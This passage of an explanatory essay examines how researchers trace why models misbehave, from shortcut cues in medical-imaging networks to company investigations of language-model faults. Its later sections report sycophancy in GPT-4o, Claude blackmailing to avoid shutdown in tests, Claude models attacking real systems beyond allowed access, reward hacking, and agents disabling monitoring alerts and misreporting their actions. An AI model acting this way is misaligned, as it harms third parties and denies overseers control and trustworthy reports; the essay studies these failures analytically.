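The drop could have had causes other than shortcuts, so the researchers checked other explanations. Simpler models showed just as large a drop, which counts against the idea that the networks were too complex. The label might also have meant different things in the two sets of images. Publications tend to print X-rays with visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient's lungs can look normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image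 as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

The researchers looked for the shortcuts using *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a model's answer. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the shoulders and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

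DeGrave and colleagues then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. Their figures imply that the swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. Pasting anything into an image might change a network's prediction, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's odds as much as the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much. In another negative image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

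A good score at a new hospital wouldn't have ruled out shortcuts either. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from other hospitals, and if either is correlated with COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a network that relies on it will pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. They measured the half of the performance that disappeared in Spain, but had to infer how much of the rest came from shortcuts.

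*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) discusses chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Programs that detect collapsed lungs perform worse when tested only on images without drains. This suggests that they rely partly on the drains, although excluding treated patients may also remove the most obvious cases.

Developers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before they train on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, a model trained on the dataset could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals assembled. The networks test only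 the properties they were built to detect, so those three collections could still contain telltale markers.

### Inferring race from scans

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that neural networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. The study measured performance by the AUC, which here is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient of the race in question than to a random patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, including images from hospitals that had supplied no training data, and 0.81 for mammograms.

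Gichoya and colleagues then tested a long list of explanations.

| Possible source of the information | Test | AUC or result |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| | Test the image models within each range of body-mass index | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
| Diseases | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | At most 0.61 |
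| | Test on X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| | Train on data with equal disease rates | 0.75 |
| Bone density | Cap the brightness of the brightest pixels | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Average brightness of different tissues | Predict race from this alone | 0.50 |
| Effects of social conditions that build up with age or differ by sex | Compare age groups, and men with women | No appreciable difference |
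| Age, sex, diseases and build together | Predict race from all of these | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Scanner or hospital | Train on images from one type of equipment or one site | Still accurate |
| Fine texture or broad shapes | Filter out one or the other | Still accurate until the filtering became extreme |
| Image quality | Add noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| | Blur the images | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| One part of the image | Cover the regions that saliency maps highlight | At least 0.67 |
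| | Remove any one ninth of the image | Hardly any change |

None of these explains why the networks can identify race. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes so heavily that the radiologists among them couldn't tell they were looking at an X-ray, the networks could still do so from the fine texture that remained.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports results for separate parts of the image. Removing any one ninth of the image left an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91. Networks given only one ninth reached 0.87 or 0.88 with any piece from the top row, but 0.60 with the piece at the bottom centre. Information about race therefore seems to be spread over much of the image, with many parts able to substitute for each other. Removing one suspected source at a time is a poor way to find causes of this kind because the remaining sources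 can have the same effect, as when correcting one of five mislabelled cars changes nothing.

Tests that use recorded variables have a different weakness. Body-mass index predicts race badly, but an X-ray shows much more about a person's build than that one number. The score of 0.75 after training with equal disease rates may mean that diseases contribute more than the other tests suggest. Alternatively, the networks may just have had fewer images to learn from, since people usually equalise rates by discarding data.

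The ability varies by type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could accurately predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but not race. Their weak predictions of race carried over poorly to another institution and seemed to come from predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data.

A network trained for another purpose can also learn information about race. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect diseases, then kept its weights fixed and trained only a new last layer to predict race. The resulting model reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. This shows that the disease network *encodes* race, meaning that one can work out race from the network's internal numbers, but not that it uses race to make its diagnoses. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to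 make use of this capability", but they base this on unequal performance in earlier studies, which could have other causes.

### Varying what a model encodes

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, developed a way to test whether an encoded attribute causes unfairness. They wanted to allow for legitimate uses of such attributes, since age really does affect the risk of many diseases. They therefore count the use of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without improving its performance considerably. For a model that detects fluid round the lungs in chest X-rays, the test works like this:

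1. Add a second output to the network, which predicts the patient's age from the same internal numbers as the diagnosis.
2. Train the network on both tasks, and vary how the age task affects the shared weights. A positive setting strengthens the encoding of age. A negative setting reverses the updates, so that training removes information about age.
3. Repeat this for 25 settings with five seeds each, which gives 125 models.
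4. For each model, freeze the shared weights and train a fresh output to predict age. The smaller its error, the more strongly the model encodes age.
5. Measure how much the model's rates of correct detections and false alarms change with age. This is its unfairness.
6. Calculate the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness over all the models that perform acceptably. A significant correlation indicates a shortcut.

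To check the test, Brown and colleagues also made two altered versions of the training data. In one, they dropped images so that patients with fluid were on average 11.2 years older than those without it. In the other, they made the ages match. The table gives results for these versions and two other conditions. The signs are set so that a positive correlation means stronger encoding goes with more unfairness.

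| Condition and attribute | Average age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid round the lungs and age, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| The same, with a larger age gap | 11.2 years | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| The same, with ages matched | About 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race | Not applicable | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.07 |

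The first three rows are good evidence that the test works, because the correlation rose when the researchers strengthened the link between age and disease and disappeared when they removed it. They also show that encoding alone is a bad measure. Among models that encoded age about equally strongly, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on the matched data and 47% after training on the data with the larger gap.

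For enlarged hearts, some of the models that encoded race less were fairer than the original and just as accurate. The acne model was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. It encoded age strongly, but changing how strongly it did so did not significantly change the unfairness. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older people or less reliable labels for them. But the evidence against a shortcut is rather weak. The correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they accepted as evidence of a shortcut in the first row, and the two results fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold of p = 0.05.

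Because it involves training 125 variants, this method also tests a training procedure rather than one finished model. It requires data on patients' ages or races, and it shows whether a shortcut is present but not how much of the unfairness the shortcut causes. Reversing the updates can remove more than information about age. If a sign of disease is more common in older patients, the network may lose information about that sign too, just as lengthening a man's hair also gave him a beard.

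### Explanation tools and unsuspected shortcuts

All of these tests require a suspected cause. Explanation tools such as saliency maps might suggest one, as they did for DeGrave and colleagues, but researchers have found them unreliable for this purpose. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested such tools on models that demonstrably relied on artificial cues the researchers had planted in image datasets. The study examined whether the tools would reveal the cue to a user who didn't know about it. It covered saliency maps and similar methods, rankings of influential training examples, and concept tests, which measure how sensitive a model is to an idea such as "stripes".

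The tools were ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. A saliency map can highlight the background, but it can't show whether the model is using the blur or the scenery. Concept tests have a more basic problem, because the user has to choose which concept to test. Adebayo and colleagues also found that saliency methods sometimes suggested that a model relied on a planted cue when it did not.

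*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favorable conclusion about some of these tools. It scores a tool by how well its explanations distinguish models that rely on a shortcut from models that don't. A tool could score well and still not help much in practice, because a developer with one suspect model usually has no clean version to compare it with.

The COVID-19 study shows a sensible way to use such tools. The saliency maps drew attention to the markers, which were easy to see, and the researchers then treated them as a possible cause and tested this by swapping them. The evidence comes from the swap, and it would have been just as good if somebody had guessed that the markers were worth testing.

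### Changing components of a language model

Developers can intervene on a model's internal components as well as its input. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) borrows a method for this from medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. The drug then has an indirect effect through the aspirin and a direct effect through everything else. In the paper, a component of a language model, such as a single neuron, takes the place of the aspirin.

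Researchers give the model a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and divide the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". In an invented example, this ratio is 0.2. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises it to 6, so the total effect of the change is 6/0.2 − 1 = 29. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it has when the prompt says "man". If the ratio rises to 0.3, the indirect effect is 0.3/0.2 − 1 = 0.5. To find the direct effect, they use "man" in the prompt but hold the neuron at its value for "nurse".

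*Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), a later survey, reports that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. Some components also strengthened or weakened the effects of others, so the combined effect of several neurons may not equal the sum of their separate effects. *What Changed?* (2022) applied the method to models before and after training meant to reduce gender bias. The most important neurons were mostly in the first two layers, and these also changed the most. But the most important attention heads (components that pass information between words) differed from model to model, so a map of one model's components may be of little use for another.

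Single neurons are also awkward to target because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers now often use a *sparse autoencoder* instead, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few *features* from a long list. People find these features much easier to interpret than neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these features to remove an unwanted cue with a method called SHIFT.

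The usual test for SHIFT uses short professional biographies. Researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so it can use gender instead of profession. They then proceed as follows:

1. They find the features that have the largest effect on the classifier's answers.
2. A person looks at each feature and judges whether it has anything to do with the profession. A feature that responds to "she" and "her" does not.
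3. They switch off the irrelevant features.
4. They test the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that, after this treatment, the classifier named the right profession in 88.5% of cases overall and 76.0% in the group where it was least accurate. Its answers matched the person's gender 54.0% of the time, where 50% would mean no connection. SHIFT made this repair without using biographies of male nurses or female professors, so it could help developers who can't balance their data because they lack examples that don't fit the shortcut.

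An autoencoder doesn't capture everything in the model's internal numbers, and researchers can't switch off what it misses. *Decoding Dark Matter* trained autoencoders that specialise in rarer concepts and used them in SHIFT, which raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 12.5%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method called CircuitLasso on three language models. CircuitLasso identified professions about as accurately as SHIFT, with a similarly weak connection to gender, but used fewer features and took much less time, particularly on large models.

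These results are impressive, but the researchers had put the link between gender and profession into the data, so they knew which features to look for. A reviewer who doesn't suspect a shortcut may still recognise it in a list of features, an advantage over a saliency map. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, also describes software that searches large collections of text for narrow patterns in a model's behaviour and identifies the features behind them, without anyone choosing examples by hand. But somebody must still understand each feature well enough to judge it. Step 2 might therefore fail for the X-ray models, because radiologists can't see what identifies a patient's race.

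### From a cue to its origin

Tests on inputs and components can show which cue a model uses, but not why it learned to use that cue. Suppose the developers edit the images of all 120 night pedestrians the detector missed so that each wears a light coat, and the detector now finds 80 of them. The detector evidently depends on contrast between clothing and background. The test would give the same result whether the detector learned this because the training set had few night images, because the annotators overlooked people in dark coats, or because the network shrinks images until only high-contrast figures remain visible.

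Sometimes the training data leave little doubt that a model uses a shortcut. In the COVID-19 collection, the style of the markers correlated with the label because the images came from different places, so a network trained on those images could use it to predict the label. But a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on it. Brown and colleagues found a shortcut where patients with and without the condition differed in age by about three years, but no clear sign of one where they differed by almost 19. D'Amour and colleagues also found that networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can depend on different cues.

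Balakrishnan and colleagues propose that engineers add training photographs of long-haired men and short-haired women of all races, instead of photographs of dark-skinned women in general. The proposal is reasonable, but it assumes that a shortage of such photographs made the classifiers rely on hair, which only retraining can test. Balancing face datasets by gender or race didn't reliably close the gaps in face recognition, and balancing them by hair length could also fail.

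Engineers can use the result to choose which retraining test to run first. If the model detects 80 of the 120 missed pedestrians once they are shown in a light coat, the developers have good reason to build D′ by adding or relabelling images of people in dark clothing. Adding more night images of people in reflective jackets would probably waste money.

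## What developers found when they investigated misbehaving models

Companies that sell language models can run all of these tests on them because they have the weights, the training data and the records of each training run. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published several accounts of how they searched for the cause of a fault. Outsiders mostly can't repeat these searches. Murray and colleagues could delete 250 examples from Tülu 3's training data because Ai2 had published them, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that for ChatGPT. Readers therefore have to judge each account by whether the tests it describes could have ruled out other explanations.

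### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Developers call this *sycophancy*. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

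Restoring the old version removed the whole update, so the update clearly caused the problem, but this didn't show which of its several changes were responsible. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests small adjustments to training separately and then combines them in one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, one of which added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

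In its "early assessment", OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

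The evidence fits two explanations equally well. OpenAI's changes to the model may have interacted, or, more simply, each may have made the model slightly more sycophantic and these small effects added up. OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy, so the separate changes looked good only on other measures, and a small increase in sycophancy from each could have gone unnoticed. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would have to train models with different combinations of the changes and measure sycophancy in each, which it did not report doing.

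OpenAI's existing checks gave conflicting results. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. It then added tests for sycophancy and said that behavioural problems could now block a release. It could take both steps without knowing which change had caused the problem. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to refine its core training techniques, which would require a more exact diagnosis.

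### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates a sillier fault in more detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. With GPT-5.4 the habit grew, and OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it:

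(66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78.

OpenAI considered whether the model had picked up an internet trend, but then its mentions of goblins should have been more evenly spread. The system prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. The prompt didn't explain why the mentions became more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training behind the personality.

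The researchers took answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with these words. Comparing answers to the same task controls for subject matter, since a question about fantasy games is more likely to produce goblins than one about tax. But answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, which could explain their higher scores because the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. OpenAI doesn't report replacing "goblin" with a dull word and scoring the same answer again, which would test whether the word itself raised the score.

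The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, so the researchers also had to explain why goblins appeared without it. They tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. They concluded that the habit had spread from answers with the prompt to answers without it. They also proposed a loop in which the reward makes goblins more common, developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the habit from those examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. If the loop is real, the choice of reward led to biased training data, and changing the reward alone would not have removed that bias.

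The parallel rise is good evidence of spreading but not proof, because a second reward that applied to all answers could also have raised both rates. Later events support OpenAI's account. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which removed a trigger without changing the model's weights, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

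GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. The company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training examples with creature words, but it did not publish how often a model trained after both changes mentioned goblins. Even a return to the normal rate wouldn't show how much the reward and the examples had each contributed, because OpenAI changed them together.

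### Blackmail in tests of Claude

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI models would do harm to protect themselves or their goals. In the best-known scenario, a model working at a fictional company reads emails showing that someone plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. This result is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic's researchers as saying they had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm".

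In May 2026 the company explained the behaviour in a short post, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, and a longer technical one. The technical post, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. Training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Claude had carried the behaviour over from other training, such as training to improve its abilities.
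3. Safety training had left a gap, and in situations it didn't cover, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Claude 4's developers think a gap in its safety training was largely responsible for its behavior in the blackmail test. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, whereas in the test the model acts by itself and uses tools such as email.

In one test, developers ran a small version of the post-training, mainly on safety data, on a smaller model. The rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and levelled off early. If the safety training had been accidentally rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen, so the result is evidence against that explanation.

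The evidence that other training did not cause the misbehavior is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small model differently, then trained them all with reinforcement learning. Even the version without special preparation behaved better afterwards, which the researchers took as evidence against both rival explanations. But the reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment did not test whether reinforcement learning on coding or mathematics makes blackmail more likely.

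Two other experiments support the idea of a gap more directly. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI was named Claude, and more often when it had another name. This suggests that safety training had tied good conduct partly to the name Claude. In the other experiment, researchers trained the base model of Sonnet 4 (the model before post-training) on harmful requests, with and without tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. Misbehaviour fell somewhat faster with these additions, even though the tools were never useful for the requests.

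Most of the published figures are about remedies. They come from different models and tests, so together they don't show a single decline from 96%.

| Model | Added training | Test | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | None | Blackmail | Up to 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | Average of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | Same average | 15% |
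| Claude Sonnet 4 | Similar examples whose answers also reason about ethics | Same average | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A larger set of those, about 85 million tokens | Same average | About 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 million tokens of advice to users who face a dilemma | Same average | About 1% |
| Experimental model | Ordinary conversations only | Blackmail | 65% |
| Experimental model | Documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and stories of well-behaved AI | Blackmail | 19% |

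The quality of the answers seems to matter more than their number. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut their datasets to 8,000 conversations each. When they also left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit the company's principles, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. Most of the benefit therefore came from the rewriting.

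These are good tests of what makes the remedy work, but they don't identify what caused the blackmail. The advice data contain only conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude comments on it. If the cause was a lack of safety training with tools, the remedy worked without adding any such training. It may have compensated for the lack, as extra night images can compensate for bad labels.

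Anthropic also found that a model can get a perfect score on a test and still have the original weakness. It trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas like those in the tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which received the broader remedies instead. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes other kinds of misconduct by AI agents, such as altering records and hiding a change to code, which a blackmail test would not catch.

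### Stories about evil AI

Anthropic made a stronger claim in a post on X, which Gulf News quotes in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. It wrote that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica put this claim in its headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

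The finding about safety training doesn't show that the model learned blackmail from writing about AI. A model could learn it in pretraining from crime novels, news reports and office gossip that never mention AI. The test scenario reads like the opening of a thriller, and a model may resort to blackmail because it is continuing the thriller, without any particular ideas about machines. The experiment with names also fits this explanation, since an AI with another name is easier to treat as a character.

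Kutasov and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. To test this, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories in which an AI behaves well, then on ordinary conversations. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model misbehaved much less than one trained without them.

This counteracts the suspected cause without removing it. Also, the other model was trained on no stories, so the comparison can't show whether the benefit comes from the good conduct in the stories or from training on any long narratives about AI. The second explanation is plausible because, in OpenAI's midtraining experiment, documents about good conduct and documents about bad conduct had much the same effect on behavior in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what the stories must contain to produce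 the benefit.

Removing the suspected stories would mean pretraining a model without them. The closest published test, by Tice and colleagues, gave little evidence that such text does harm. There is therefore moderate evidence that Claude's behaviour came from pretraining, but only weak evidence that it came from stories about evil AI.

### Cybersecurity tests on the real internet

During 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems in four incidents while taking part in cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions for each exercise, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The error explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they carried on despite signs that the systems were real.

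In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and blamed two faults in the models, *biased reasoning* (reading the evidence selectively in favour of carrying on) and recklessness (a readiness to do harm to finish a task). The press did not always notice the change. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that a model had simply believed what it was told.

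For part of the September assessment, researchers restarted the model from a point in the record of an incident, changed the evidence it saw and repeated the run many times. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. When nothing was changed, it acted against the company's website in 69% of reruns. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old made little difference (67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading data. An explicit prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero. Opus 4.7's behavior therefore depended on signs that the attack was forbidden, and hardly at all on whether the target looked real.

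The result was different for Claude Mythos 5. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as simulated, but clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the mistaken belief had been driving its actions, weaker evidence should have had some effect on them. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions in July from the models' own statements.

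### Looking for the cause in training

The researchers then asked what in the training had produced the biased reasoning. They wrote 12 scenarios designed to provoke it, ran each one five times on each model, and had another model grade the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

One possible cause was the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Automated classifiers searched the training records of five models for attempts at a task in which the model recognised a rule and then justified getting round it. Most cases were mild. In 42% of those flagged for Mythos 5, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check the rule. The share of attempts flagged fell from 3.4% early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0% late in training, and it did not rise appreciably for the other four models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the rewards don't directly encourage biased reasoning.

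That inference is sensible, but a steady rate could also mean that the rewards preserve a habit that training would otherwise remove. The measure also predicts behaviour poorly. For Claude Opus 5, the share flagged was 2.7% both early and late in training, but its average grade on the 12 scenarios improved from about 4.4 to 1.7.

Another possible cause was training on imitation websites. In about 0.025% of its training attempts, Mythos 5 excused a reckless or dishonest act by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these cases came from faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. Because the surroundings really were simulated, a model could learn from them to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure. But this doesn't explain why Mythos 5 behaved worse than other models. Within the relevant groups of tasks, its rate of such excuses late in training was 0.14%, lower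 than Opus 5's 0.21%. Only its rate early in training, 0.65%, stands out, and Anthropic gives no early rates for the other models.

The best evidence comes from a comparison of two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one with tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained the other without these tasks but with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference in test results was within the normal variation between runs.

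After the incidents, the researchers took a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks.

| Model | Average grade for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Copy from midway through training | 5.2 |
| The same copy, trained onward with more alignment tasks | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |

The shared first part of training removes much of the random variation, as in Biderman and colleagues' pronoun experiment. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. This admission is somewhat more credible because it doesn't flatter the company. However, the new branch had a broader set of tasks than the one Anthropic had dropped. The comparison therefore shows that a broad set reduces biased reasoning, but only suggests that the original tasks would have prevented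 the incident.

Anthropic also suspects *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by a method its developers didn't intend. Researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to do this. In a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had made on the AI company Hugging Face, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight released models ever did. So training that encourages reward hacking can be enough to produce such an attack. The experiment doesn't show that reward hacking caused the real incidents, and Mythos 5 was among the models that never carried out the attack.

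Anthropic did not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning has declined, although nobody had been tracking it during training. Opus and Sonnet models from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 had average grades of roughly 4.5 to 5.9, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5, 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. The company credits better training tasks, but these models differ in many other ways, so the trend alone can't confirm this.

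The trend also does not explain the worst behaviour. Mythos 5 reasoned with less bias than most of its predecessors, yet it took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs in a simulated version of the cybersecurity exercise. No other model exceeded 39%. Opus 5, which had one of the best grades for reasoning, took such an action in 31% of runs, compared with 22% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns against ranking models closely by this test, in which an automated tester tries to provoke harm. Still, the biased reasoning whose origin the company traced was probably not the only cause of Mythos 5's unusual behaviour.

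Besides repairing faulty tasks and adding alignment training, Anthropic took measures that don't depend on the cause of the misbehavior. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

Outsiders will be able to check some of this. Anthropic has published the record of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and employees. Readers can dispute what Mythos 5's reasoning shows, but they can't repeat the branched training run.

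### Incident reports from OpenAI

OpenAI's own inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses reward hacking and difficult tasks that offered no safe way out. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports a more exact hypothesis from Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two other outside researchers, who examined how the test scored its agents. An agent that couldn't answer a question got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating.

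If success scores 1 and failure 0, an agent that can't answer honestly scores 0 by admitting it. If cheating succeeds undetected with probability u, the agent's expected score from cheating is u, which is never below 0 and usually above it. Knox thinks this incentive was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. Knox's explanation resembles Anthropic's finding about impossible tasks, and OpenAI could test the explanation by training one model with a penalty for cheating and another without.

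On 16 September 2026 the company introduced a regular procedure for such disclosures in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. They are individual cases and don't indicate how often misalignment occurs, as OpenAI stresses in a passage quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company can now publish a case before it has found the cause, so the reports vary in what they explain. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes three that bear on causes:

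- Agents working together on a spreadsheet uploaded it to a public website. A faulty file system had kept them from opening each other's files. OpenAI repaired it and later switched off live internet access during training. The fault explains why the agents needed another route, but not why they chose one that exposed the file.
- An unreleased model wrote stray instructions into the summaries it used to continue its own work, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries and no obvious reward for writing them, which counts against the simplest explanation.
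- GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used its summaries to tell itself to conceal mistakes. OpenAI's monitoring found this kind of behaviour in 2.15% of summaries from that model's training and 0.27% from GPT-6 Astra's. The eightfold difference can't be assigned to a cause, because the models differ in more than one respect.

OpenAI is still investigating two incidents from October 2026 in which its coding agents weakened a system that watches for misbehaviour. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not "yet have a satisfying explanation" and is assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), OpenAI has suggested a more innocent explanation, that the agents may have put their assigned work first without properly understanding what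 the monitoring was for.

In the 3 October case, the agents plausibly misunderstood an instruction. A researcher had told the agent not to send messages, to prevent leaks, and the agents applied this to the monitoring system's alerts. OpenAI could test this by rerunning the task with one added sentence saying that alerts must continue. If the agents still switched them off, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation. Misunderstanding explains the 6 October case less well, because another agent had warned that the monitoring must not be disabled even temporarily, and the agent responsible later gave a false account of what it had removed.

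## Choosing a measure from a suspected cause

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy before it knew which change had caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, since those tests would be useful whatever the cause. Many other remedies work only if the developers are right about the cause, so an investigation is most useful when its result could change what they do next.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

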